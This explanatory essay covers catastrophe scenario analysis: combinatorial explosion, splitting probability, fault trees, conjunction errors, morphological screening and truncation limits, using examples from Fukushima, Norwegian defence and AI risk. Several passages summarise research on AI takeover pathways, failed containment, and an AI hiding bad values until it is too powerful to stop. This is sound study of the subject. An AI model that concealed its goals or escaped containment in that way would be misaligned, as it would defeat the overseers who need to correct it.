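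The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the public health body for England, has divided disease more finely. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) gives each health hazard its own reasonable worst case, though only one. When UKHSA announced the publication in June 2026, it grouped the hazards under seven themes, including respiratory, gastrointestinal and vector-borne infections. A planner who wants to know what a mosquito-borne outbreak would require can therefore look at vector-borne infections separately from other diseases.

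### Tsunami heights at Fukushima Daiichi

A list can include a hazard and the right parameter but still give that parameter too narrow a range. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had planned for tsunamis from the start at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast. The Japanese government's investigation committee, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, traced the heights it planned for in reports published in 2011 and 2012. The original design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. In 2002 TEPCO recalculated the maximum with a newer method and raised it to 5.7 metres.

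On 11 March 2011, a tsunami reached 11.5 to 15.5 metres above sea level around four of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where the ground was at 10 metres. The water disabled emergency generators and switchboards, cooling failed, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

The height of a tsunami depends on other parameters, including the size and location of the earthquake. TEPCO's 2002 calculation took its earthquake locations from the historical record, which included no great earthquake along the deep-sea trench directly off Fukushima. That same year, a government research body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. When TEPCO's engineers used this assumption in 2008, they calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers doubted that the assumption was realistic, asked a society of civil engineers to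 study it, and left the defences unchanged.

The most important place to divide the range of tsunami heights was at 10 metres, because a tsunami slightly below that height would have flooded the pumps at the shore, while one well above it could reach the buildings and knock out the emergency power. Dividing the range from zero to 5.7 metres more finely would not have helped. A separate commission of the Japanese parliament found that TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power.

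## How combinations multiply and probability is divided among them

An analyst who splits a risk by several parameters gets one combination for every way of picking a value for each. The number of combinations is the product

N = n₁ × n₂ × … × n_k,

where k is the number of parameters and n₁, n₂ and so on are how many values each can take. The table of pandemics had 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 90. One more parameter with just two values, such as whether a vaccine already exists, would double that to 180. Ten two-valued parameters give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. This growth is the combinatorial explosion.

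Even very coarse parameters produce a long list. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes AI catastrophes along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Intent | Someone intends the harm; nobody does |
| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful; it fails at something useful |
| Entity | Humans; an AI; a combination of the two |
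| Polarity | One agent; several agents interacting |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes; feedback loops and cascades |
| Reach | Harm mostly to those involved; harm to third parties |
| Order | A first effect; a consequence of an earlier effect |

Six dimensions have two values and one has three, so there are 2⁶ × 3 = 192 possible profiles. Chin describes six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control over an AI; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict.

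The six risks cover more than six profiles because Chin marks some dimensions as "variable". For instance, a cyberattack might come from humans, an AI or both, so it covers three profiles. If "variable" means that any value is possible, the six risks cover 40 profiles, or 31 with the narrower description of gradual loss of control in Chin's summary table. Either way, roughly four-fifths of the profiles match none of the six risks.

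Some of those may not be worth studying, but others may be. Forty-eight profiles combine an intended harm with an AI that fails, as when a saboteur installs an unreliable AI in a power grid. None of the six risks fits any of these profiles. Chin chose the six because people commonly discuss them, and says that they are not exhaustive.

Each profile still covers a range of scenarios. For example, a chemical attack and a cyberattack, each by a human with the help of one AI, have the same profile, though they need very different defences. Adding a dimension for the type of weapon would separate them, but if it had five values, there would be 960 profiles.

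### Combinations of events

The count grows faster still when events can combine, as Hallett asked British planners to consider. Coburn, Bowman and colleagues (2014), in *A Taxonomy of Threats for Complex Risk Management*, list 55 types of threat, from bank runs to solar storms. The number of ways to choose r types out of m, ignoring order, is

m! / (r! × (m − r)!).

With 55 types, that makes 55 × 54 / 2 = 1,485 pairs and 55 × 54 × 53 / 6 = 26,235 triples.

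One of those triples is an earthquake, a tsunami and a nuclear meltdown, which Coburn and colleagues give as an example of a cascade and which happened at Fukushima. Three events can occur in six orders, and only one of the six is that cascade. Counting each order separately gives 2,970 pairs and 157,410 triples. Distinguishing whether the second event of a pair follows within a day, a month or a year raises the number of ordered pairs to 8,910.

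Each of the 55 types can also be split by its own parameters. Pandemics had 90 combinations, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives 560 combinations of attacker, target and method for cyberattacks. A pandemic and a cyberattack could therefore coincide in 90 × 560 = 50,400 ways.

Most of these coincidences are extremely unlikely, but there are a lot of them. Suppose each of the 55 threats has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that any particular pair happens in the same year is then 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least two of the 55 happen that year is about 10%. Threats are often not independent, however. If an earthquake with a 1% annual probability causes a tsunami three times out of ten, the pair has a probability of 0.3%, thirty times higher than if the two were independent.

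### Dependencies between parameters

The same problem arises inside a single scenario, because an analyst cannot work out how common a combination is just from how common each value is. Suppose states carry out 10% of cyberattacks and 10% of all cyberattacks are on defence targets. If the two were unrelated, 1% of attacks would be by states on defence targets. But if states aim 60% of their attacks at defence targets, the figure is 6%.

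With k parameters, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs that might be related in this way. Five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45, so doubling the number of parameters more than quadruples the number of pairs to check. Three parameters can also interact in a way that you can't detect by checking pairs, and ten parameters have 120 triples.

If Chin's seven dimensions were independent, an analyst could calculate the probability of every profile from eight numbers, one for each two-valued dimension and two for the dimension with three values. (The last value of each dimension gets the remaining probability.) Without independence, the analyst may need a separate number for 191 of the 192 profiles. Nobody has the data for that, so it is tempting to assume independence just to make the calculation possible.

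A Bayesian network is a compromise in which the analyst draws arrows between the variables that directly affect each other and estimates only those relationships. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, see this as an advantage over simpler models of cyber risk, which often treat variables as independent or weakly correlated. But large networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. Jackson and colleagues think current methods cannot handle the number of interacting variables that a full account of AI risk would need.

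### Dividing the probability of a class

Splitting a class adds entries to the list without adding any probability. In a partition, the probabilities of the pieces sum to P, the probability of the class:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N = P.

Dividing a class with an annual probability of 1% equally into 560 sub-scenarios gives each one a probability of 0.01 / 560, or about 1 in 56,000 a year. An analyst who dropped every sub-scenario less likely than 1 in 10,000 a year would drop all 560 and so omit the full 1% from the analysis.

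Real probabilities are not this even. If ten of the sub-scenarios accounted for half the total, each of those ten would have a probability of 1 in 2,000, still far below 1%, and the other 550 would average 1 in 110,000.

"That particular story is very unlikely" is therefore a weak objection to a risk, because it applies to almost any story with enough detail, including true ones. In 2018, the probability that a new coronavirus would appear in Wuhan in late 2019 and cause a pandemic was tiny, but the probability of some pandemic within a few years was not. To dismiss the risk, a critic has to argue that the whole class of scenarios is improbable. Rejecting scenarios one by one does not show this unless the critic also adds up the probability that remains.

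Events that are each rare can be frequent as a group. Coburn and colleagues proposed writing a scenario with an annual probability of 1% for each of their 55 threats. They pointed out that, if the threats were independent, a company should expect to face one of these scenarios about every two years, since 55 × 0.01 = 0.55 a year.

As with the pipe breaks, adding up the probabilities can reveal a mistake. People find it hard to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000. If an expert estimated each of the 560 sub-scenarios separately and never went below 1 in 10,000, the total would be at least 5.6%, even though the probability of the whole class is only 1%. An expert asked only about the class would not make this mistake, but might forget some of the sub-scenarios it includes.

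### Routes joined by AND and OR

A sub-scenario usually has several steps, and its probability depends on whether all the steps must happen or any one of them is enough. For two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. Each further AND can only lower a probability or leave it the same, and each further OR can only raise it or leave it the same.

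Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use both in a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They consider the case in which people build a "seed" AI that improves itself, or builds better successors, until it is superintelligent and could take over the world. Near the top of the tree are six conditions joined by AND:

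- superintelligence is possible by this route;
- someone creates a seed AI;
- attempts to contain the AI fail;
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

If any one of these is false, this kind of catastrophe does not happen. Taken alone, the list makes the outcome look rather unlikely, because six things have to go wrong.

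Lower down, the tree has many ORs. People could create a seed AI with a new design, by copying a whole human brain in software, or in some other way. Copying a brain requires three steps joined by AND: scanning it, turning the scan into a digital model, and running the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each step has a probability of 0.5 given the ones before, so the whole route has a probability of 0.125. If a new design has a probability of 0.3, "some other way" has 0.05, and the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.875 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 42%, compared with the 12.5% an analyst would get by modelling only brain copying.

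Barrett and Baum put a catch-all "other" branch in several parts of the tree, similar to the category Kaplan and Garrick proposed for unlisted scenarios. But the whole tree covers only AIs that improve themselves. In *Risk Analysis and Risk Management*, Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a simpler tree with an OR at that point, because humans might also build a superintelligence directly.

Barrett and Baum could not decide whether two of their gates should be AND or OR, so they labelled both "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. One gate concerns four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to later training, and anything else. If any one of these is enough to make the AI's goals safe, a problem arises only when all four fail, which is an AND. If the AI needs all four, a single failure is enough to cause a problem,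 which is an OR. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of a problem is about 6% with the AND and about 94% with the OR. Better estimates of the four failure rates would do little to settle which gate is right, because that depends on how the measures work together.

A year later Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, put numbers on the six conditions. They used a disagreement between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom worries that an AI with bad values could hide them until it was too powerful to stop. Goertzel thinks it would give itself away first. He is also more optimistic that people can teach an AI good values, and that an AI might develop them without being taught. Baum and his co-authors turned these positions into probabilities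 themselves, and then weighted them by how convincing they found each argument:

| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.905 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

They set the probabilities of the other three conditions to 1 for convenience, so the last row is also their probability of catastrophe. This assumption probably makes the result too high. If the chance that anyone creates a seed AI were 0.2, the weighted figure would drop from 25% to 5%. They stress that the figures are illustrative, took little effort to produce, and could in some cases be wrong by orders of magnitude.

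Safeguards can also fail together, as the two pumps could in a flood. An AI that is clever enough to escape containment may also be clever enough to fool the people checking its goals. Suppose containment and goal safety each fail half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both fail, but the true chance is 40% if goal safety fails 80% of the time when containment has failed.

### The dispute over multiplying stages

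Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, advised against this kind of multiplication, in which an event is broken into stages and each is given a probability. His main example in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a post written during the 2016 American primaries, came from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and given each a probability of 50%, for a total of about 2%. Trump, who later won the nomination, had passed four of the six by the time Yudkowsky wrote. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction market prices implied 74%.

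Yudkowsky blamed three errors. People estimate the probability of each stage from how things look today, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have already happened. For example, a candidate who has won four times is probably stronger than he seemed at the start. People also forget that some routes to the outcome may skip a stage. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. If ten stages each have a true probability of 95%, the chance of passing them all is about 60%, but someone who cautiously estimates 80% for each will get about 11%.

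The post also criticised the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had used many stages to estimate the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes on purpose, because one route seemed far likelier than any other. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems a fair request, since one famous miss is little evidence of how often the method fails.

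The equation itself is beyond dispute. The probability that A, B, C and D all happen is exactly

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A, B and C).

People can reasonably doubt whether anyone can estimate the later terms. The person who reposted Yudkowsky's piece gave an example from cryonics. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. Few people would think to revise their estimates of the later stages that far. Errors at different stages can also share a cause. A forecaster who underestimates how quickly AI will improve is likely to do so at several stages, and multiplying the estimates compounds the mistake.

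Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a well-known argument of this type. Its chain of premises ends with AI systems permanently disempowering humanity, and Carlsmith puts the probability of the whole chain above 10%. He recognises that adding premises tends to lower the estimate, but thinks that using too few can hide how many separate things have to be true. He treats his result as a lower bound because catastrophe could come by routes outside the chain. This answers the complaint about missing routes, as long as readers do not mistake his figure for the total risk from AI.

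Adding probabilities can produce the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that if someone slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes to an outcome, the total will be much too high. Ten separate routes with a true probability of 2% each add up to 20%. At 5% each, which may sound just as modest, they add up to 50%. People rarely write down the sum. They are more likely to call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the listener to imagine a large number.

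Adding probabilities also gives the wrong total when the routes overlap. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone builds a seed AI and that, if so, each of ten independent routes to catastrophe has a 30% chance. Each route then has a 6% chance overall, and adding the ten gives 60%. But every route requires the seed AI, so the total can't exceed 20%. It is about 19%, because at least one of the ten routes is almost certain to lead to catastrophe if the AI is built.

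Neither error is a reason to avoid breaking risks down into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends splitting a step until an expert can estimate it, but leaving out any step that the scenario does not need or that repeats an earlier way of failing. It also warns that detailed steps miss some of the ways an attack could succeed, which an expert judging the step as a whole might have allowed for. When there are data on how often the whole step succeeds, splitting it may only make the estimate worse.

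### When detail makes an event seem likelier

People often raise their estimates as a scenario becomes more specific, although all of this assumes that they at least lower them. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on the rule that "A and B" can never be more probable than B alone.

In the best known of their experiments on conjunctions, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda in a way that fitted a feminist much better than a bank teller. They asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. They called this error the conjunction fallacy.

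Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students might have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer sensible. They gave another 75 people a reworded option, which made clear that the bank teller might or might not be a feminist, and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as likelier. When they asked people which statement they would bet $10 on, 56% chose the more detailed one. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a rating scale.

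Expertise in the subject did not help much. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but rarely partial paralysis. On average, 91% of the physicians ranked a pair like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above the rare symptom alone.

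The error is much less common when the question is about numbers of people instead of probabilities. Some psychologists take this, along with the ambiguity of words like "probable", as a sign that part of the effect comes from how people understand the question. That may well be true of the Linda problem, but this explanation is harder to apply to the forecasting experiments.

In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates to estimate the probability of several events in 1983, on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. For one question, half the students considered a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half considered an earthquake in California that caused a flood in which more than 1,000 people drowned. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, although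 the first event includes the second.

That July they asked similar questions of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

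*Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody had reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". But because no individual gave contradictory answers, the results can't show which group was closer to the truth. Mentioning the earthquake may have made a flood seem too likely, or it may have reminded students of a real cause that the others had overlooked, in which case 2.2% was too low. Asking about specific causes can therefore reveal risks that a general question misses, but an analyst would have to check the answers against the total for the class. In the flood experiment, the estimate for one cause in one state exceeded the estimate for all floods of that size in North America, even without adding hurricanes or failed dams.

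## How impossible and negligible combinations are removed

Most combinations in a large scenario space are not worth studying, because they contradict themselves or are too unlikely or too minor to matter. Analysts call removing them screening. Screening has to take less work than studying each combination, so analysts either judge pairs of values, which are far fewer, or have a computer drop every combination below a set probability.

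### General morphological analysis

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky devised general morphological analysis for problems with many parameters that are hard to quantify. He checked combinations by hand, and software followed in the mid-1990s. Ritchey (2015) explains the computer-aided version in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*.

The analyst begins with a grid of parameters and their values, like the earlier table of pandemics. The analyst then checks whether each pair of values from different parameters can coexist, and a computer deletes every combination that contains an incompatible pair.

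The pandemic grid has 90 combinations and 61 pairs. Suppose the analyst decides that a disease spread through blood or sex could never make a large share of a population ill. Ruling out that pair removes six combinations, because it occurs with each of two values for when people become infectious and each of three fatality ratios. The judgment sounds reasonable, but there is evidence against it, since HIV has infected about a quarter of the adults in Eswatini.

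Checking 61 pairs to sort 90 combinations saves little work. The saving grows with the grid, because k parameters with n values each give

combinations = nᵏ, but pairs = n² × k(k − 1)/2.

Six parameters with five values each have 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of values. Ritchey's largest example, nine parameters with four values each, has 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs, which a patient group could check in a few days.

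A combination of six values contains 15 pairs, and it survives only if all 15 are allowed. If the group forbids a fifth of the pairs at random, about 3.5% of the combinations survive (0.8¹⁵), or roughly 550 of the 15,625. Real exclusions aren't random, but 3.5% is within the range of 1% to 10% that Ritchey gives for most grids.

Each pair occurs in 5⁴ = 625 combinations, so wrongly forbidding one pair rules out all 625. Other exclusions would have removed most of these anyway, but about 27 would have survived, and nobody reviews them once they are deleted. If the group wrongly allows a pair, a similar number of bad combinations stay on the list, where someone may still notice them.

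Some pairs are logically contradictory. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, building only in the largest cities contradicted a promise of equal shelter quality for everyone. More often, pairs are ruled out on empirical grounds. A strategy of preventing earthquakes, for example, is impossible with present technology. Ritchey also allows normative exclusions, such as a rule against giving rescue services specialised equipment without training. These suit policy design but do not belong in a list of catastrophes, because an unacceptable event can still happen.

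Ritchey warns beginners against finding conflicts everywhere. The group should forbid a pair only if the two values conflict directly, not because each is linked to a third parameter. For example, it might rule out "a lone attacker" together with "a million deaths" because individuals rarely have the means to kill so many. But means is a separate parameter, and if one of its values is an engineered virus, forbidding this pair also removes the scenario in which a lone attacker kills a million people with the virus.

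Judging values in pairs can also leave impossible combinations on the list. A lone gunman could attack ten cities over a year, or strike within a single hour, and a group of gunmen could attack ten cities within an hour. Each pair of values is possible, but a lone gunman can't attack ten cities within an hour. Leaving such combinations on the list is a nuisance, but it does less harm than deleting possible ones.

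### A grid of threats to Norway

Johansen, in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, describes a full application to national security. In 2006 a small group of experts at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) set out to classify every external threat to Norway for a review by the country's chief of defence. They used four parameters:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Actor | State; network; business; individual or individuals |
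| Goal | Regime change; political concessions; military exercises or intelligence gathering; economic gain |
| Method | Military control of the whole country; control of part of it; denying access to an area; symbolic use of force; peacetime operations; attacks on infrastructure or people; economic force; crime |
| Means | Large-scale military force; limited military force; large-scale non-military force; limited non-military force; economic sanctions; other |

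The grid has 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 combinations and 176 pairs of values. After the experts judged the pairs, 12 combinations (1.6%) remained. The group merged these into six scenario classes: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, crime, and military operations in peacetime.

The most consequential judgment was that no state could take military control of the whole of Norway. The group could identify only Russia as a candidate, and concluded that it would need such a large build-up of forces that Norway and its NATO allies would have time to prepare a defence. Forbidding the pairing of a state with full military control removed 24 combinations (four goals times six means). Because the group thought regime change required full control, it also dropped all 192 combinations with that goal, some of which had already been removed. These exclusions eliminated both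 the most extreme goal and the most extreme method the experts could think of, which they had deliberately put at the ends of their ranges.

I think the practical loss was smaller than this suggests. A state that tried to conquer Norway and failed would probably still seize some territory with a large force, which is the scenario Johansen calls a strategic attack. But an invasion was excluded because it was expected to fail, and governments sometimes start wars they can't win. That judgment also depends on Russia's forces and NATO's readiness, which can change.

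Johansen notes that changing the judgment on any pair would change the result, and recommends testing alternatives. Here, that would mean allowing full control by a state and checking which combinations return. Running a few such tests on the most doubtful exclusions would take little effort compared with the original work.

FFI later pointed out that the group had named Russia in its analysis as a possible military threat about a year before the country attacked Georgia in August 2008. In January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the institute published a revision of the scenario classes, *Scenario classes for force structure planning* (Johansen, 2022). Its researchers revised the whole set of scenarios during 2022 and 2023, according to FFI's *Forsvarsanalysen 2024* (2024).

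*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses a much larger grid for advanced AI. Its 14 parameters, which include how suddenly AI improves, who develops it, how countries compete and how strong governance is, give 15,116,544 combinations. The 1,120 items kept after a consistency check are pairs of values, not whole scenarios, so the figure isn't comparable with Johansen's twelve. It is also higher than the 1,081 different pairs that the grid's 47 values could form, which suggests that it includes some pairs twice.

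Kilian and colleagues then scored each pair by averaging its two values' scores from a survey of people who work on or follow AI risk. Artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, had a likelihood of 0.51. A transition in which governments and companies race to build advanced AI had 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. If these were probabilities, the pair could not be likelier than 0.51, so averaging them repeats the conjunction fallacy. The scores may still be useful for sorting pairs into rough groups, which is how Kilian and colleagues used them, but they are a poor basis for discarding anything as too unlikely.

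### The objection about unprecedented events

People judge which values can occur together largely from past events. An unprecedented catastrophe may combine values that nobody has seen in one event, so a sensible group could easily rule it out. Managers at TEPCO made this kind of judgment when they doubted that a great earthquake could happen directly off Fukushima.

Practitioners reply that the grid makes people consider combinations they would never have thought of. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, tells groups to keep an open mind about combinations that at first seem impossible or "just plain weird", because some turn out to be useful discoveries. Johansen adds that the usual alternative, writing a handful of scenarios by projecting current trends, is worse. Planners who do this tend to stay close to the most likely future, but defence planners have to prepare for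 wars, which are rare.

Ritchey advises the group to write down the reason for each judgment immediately, since people forget their reasons quickly and clients will ask for them. An outsider who disagrees with an exclusion can then find the pair of values responsible and dispute the judgment. This is an advantage over a list written from experience, which has no record of the scenarios it omits.

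This reply is convincing about proposing strange combinations, but less so about deleting them. Ritchey counts a pair as empirically incompatible if the group thinks it impossible or merely "highly improbable", but combinations that are each improbable can together be fairly likely. In the example with 15,625 combinations, if the 15,075 discarded ones were all possible and each was a tenth as likely as each of the 550 kept, they would account for about 73% of the total probability. Even if each was only a hundredth as likely, they would account for more than a fifth.

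Besides "possible" and "impossible", Ritchey's scale has a middle grade for pairs that are possible but unlikely or far-fetched, and a group can add flags such as "wild card". An analyst of catastrophes could therefore delete only the impossible pairs and keep the rest, but the list would be much longer. Ritchey observes that grids about the distant future often keep many of their combinations, because it is hard to rule anything out with confidence, and sees nothing necessarily wrong with that. The analyst still has to shorten the list, however, and needs probabilities to do so.

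### Cut-offs in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with fault trees. *A Truncation Methodology for Evaluating Large Fault Trees* (Modarres and Dezfuli, 1984) mentions trees with more than 1,000 basic events, such as a pump failing or a valve sticking. A thousand events form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. The engineers want only the minimal cut sets, which are groups of failures just large enough to cause the unwanted event. The emergency cooling in the imaginary plant had two minimal cut sets, the valve alone (probability 0.0009) and both pumps together (probability 0.0001).

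A real fault tree can have far too many cut sets to list. *A Modern Fairy Tale*, an essay on the mathematics of these assessments, says that constructing the complete set is impossible in the most important cases. The software therefore drops every cut set whose probability is below a chosen limit, which engineers call truncation. They can also truncate whole accident sequences, the paths through an event tree, by dropping those expected less often than a chosen number of times per year. *Can We Trust PSA?* (PSA stands for probabilistic safety assessment) describes the overall approach as broadly accepted and truncation as one of several approximations it uses.

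In the imaginary plant, a limit of 0.0005 makes the program drop the pair of pumps and put the chance of losing the cooling at 0.0009, which is 10% too low. Many engineers could accept that error, but they also use these models to rank components by how much each contributes to the risk, and here the pumps would appear to contribute nothing. *Method for Setting up the Truncation Limit of Probabilistic Safety Assessment* addresses this problem with stricter requirements for choosing the limit. In its examples, these requirements can reduce the relative errors in such rankings by more than a factor of ten.

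Dropping the combination in which both pumps fail would be a much bigger mistake if one event, such as the earlier flood, could disable both. That combination would then have a probability of at least 0.005 and be the most likely way to lose the cooling, but a program that treated the failures as independent would still discard it. Engineers therefore have to include shared causes before they apply the limit.

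A limit on frequency can also remove rare combinations that account for much of the expected damage. In the earlier table of pipe breaks, a limit of 1 in 200,000 a year would remove only the worst accident, which causes $20 billion of damage. That accident accounts for less than 0.01% of the breaks but 27% of the average loss. An analyst who is concerned with catastrophes should set a lower limit for the worst outcomes, or check how much expected damage the removed rows contain.

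### Screening for waste repositories

American rules from 1985 required the designers of nuclear waste repositories to estimate releases of radioactivity over 10,000 years. Analysts work from lists of features (such as a fracture in the rock), events (such as an earthquake or someone drilling into the site), and processes (such as a slow change in climate). They drop items that can't occur at the site, are too improbable, or would have too little effect, and combine the rest into scenarios.

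Screening items before combining them saves a lot of work. Thirty events that may or may not happen have more than a billion combinations, while five have 32. But an item with little effect by itself may matter in combination. A wetter climate might be harmless while the rock is intact, and an old borehole might be harmless while the rock is dry. If the analysts drop both, they never consider water running down the borehole. It is safer to check an item alongside the others before dropping it for having little effect.

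The US Environmental Protection Agency also gave a numerical limit in its guidance. Analysts could leave out categories of events with less than 1 chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million a year. Applying the limit to categories is sensible because it prevents analysts from excluding all volcanic eruptions on the grounds that each possible eruption, considered separately, falls below the limit.

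The choice of categories still takes judgment. Bonano and Baca, in *Review of Scenario Selection Approaches for Performance Assessment of High-Level Waste Repositories* (1995), compared the methods of several countries for the NRC. They found no single accepted way to choose scenarios and no agreed definition of "scenario". This can make it hard to reconcile a repository builder's list with its regulator's, because a scenario missing from one list may be part of a broader entry on the other.

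### How a cut-off can delete a whole risk

A cut-off can remove a large risk if the analyst divides it finely enough, as with the 1% annual risk split into 560 equal parts. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, splitting that risk into more than 100 equal parts puts every part below the limit, even though the total risk is unchanged. Someone who wanted to dismiss the risk could do so just by adding parameters.

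The simplest remedy is to group scenarios before applying the limit. Ten groups of 56 scenarios would each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, so all ten would be kept. The scenarios in a group should do similar harm and need a similar response, or a few terrible ones could be overlooked in a mostly mild group. Even then, the result depends on how broad the groups are, so the analyst should choose them before seeing which ones pass.

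Another remedy is to work out how much probability the discarded scenarios could contain in total. If N of them each fall below a limit c, their sum is less than N × c. For 560 scenarios and a limit of 1 in 10,000, that comes to 5.6%, so the calculation can't even rule out having discarded the entire 1%. Working backward gives a safe limit. To lose no more than a fraction f of a class with probability P, the analyst can use

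c = f × P / N.

Losing at most a tenth of the 1% risk would require a limit of 0.1 × 0.01 / 560, or 1 in 560,000 a year.

This bound is often far too cautious, because most of the discarded scenarios may be much less likely than the limit. To get better estimates, Jung, Yang and Ha built measures of the discarded probability into a fault tree analysis program (*Development of measures to estimate truncation error in fault tree analysis*, 2005). Choi and Cho used random simulation instead (*Evaluation of Truncation Error in Minimal Cut Set-Based Fault Tree Analysis*). Both approaches need a model that can still produce the discarded combinations.

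An analyst can also keep lowering the limit until the total stops changing. This is a natural check for a computer model, but it can mislead. Take the uneven version of the 1% risk, in which ten sub-scenarios have a probability of 1 in 2,000 each and the other 550 have about 1 in 110,000 each:

| Limit per year | Sub-scenarios kept | Total probability kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
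| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 560 | 1% |

The limit falls by a factor of ten between the second and third rows, but the total doesn't change. An analyst who stopped there would miss half the risk. Comparing the total with an estimate for the whole class would reveal the gap, as long as that estimate didn't come from the same list.

Lowering the limit is also much easier for engineers, who can have a computer multiply the failure rates of pumps and valves. An expert who struggles to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 has no good way to apply a limit of 1 in 560,000 to an AI catastrophe or a war. For such risks, it is probably better to estimate the probability of the whole class first, divide the class into a few broad groups, and keep the remainder as one entry with its own probability.

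## How a few scenarios are chosen to stand for hundreds

Screening usually leaves more scenarios than anyone can study in detail, so analysts pick a few and use each to represent others that resemble it. British planners, for example, used one reasonable worst case to represent every influenza pandemic. A representative scenario is useful only if the scenarios it represents would turn out much the same way, and analysts usually have to judge this before studying those scenarios.

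### SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios

In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published nine models of how much AI adds to the economic damage from cyberattacks. Its researchers began with five features that distinguish attacks: the attacker, the target, the type of attack, the attacker's purpose and the strength of the defence. They kept the first three as parameters and dropped the purpose, because it can usually be inferred from the attacker and the type of attack, and the strength of the defence, because it depends on the target.

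*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* takes its values from existing lists where possible, to make the work easy to repeat. It sorts attackers into five levels, from hobbyists with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend, through teams of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Targets come from American and British government lists of critical sectors, and types of attack come from a study of real incidents in which attackers had tried to use AI. The paper gives a total of 560 combinations, which matches 5 attacker levels × 16 sectors on the American list × 7 types of attack in the study.

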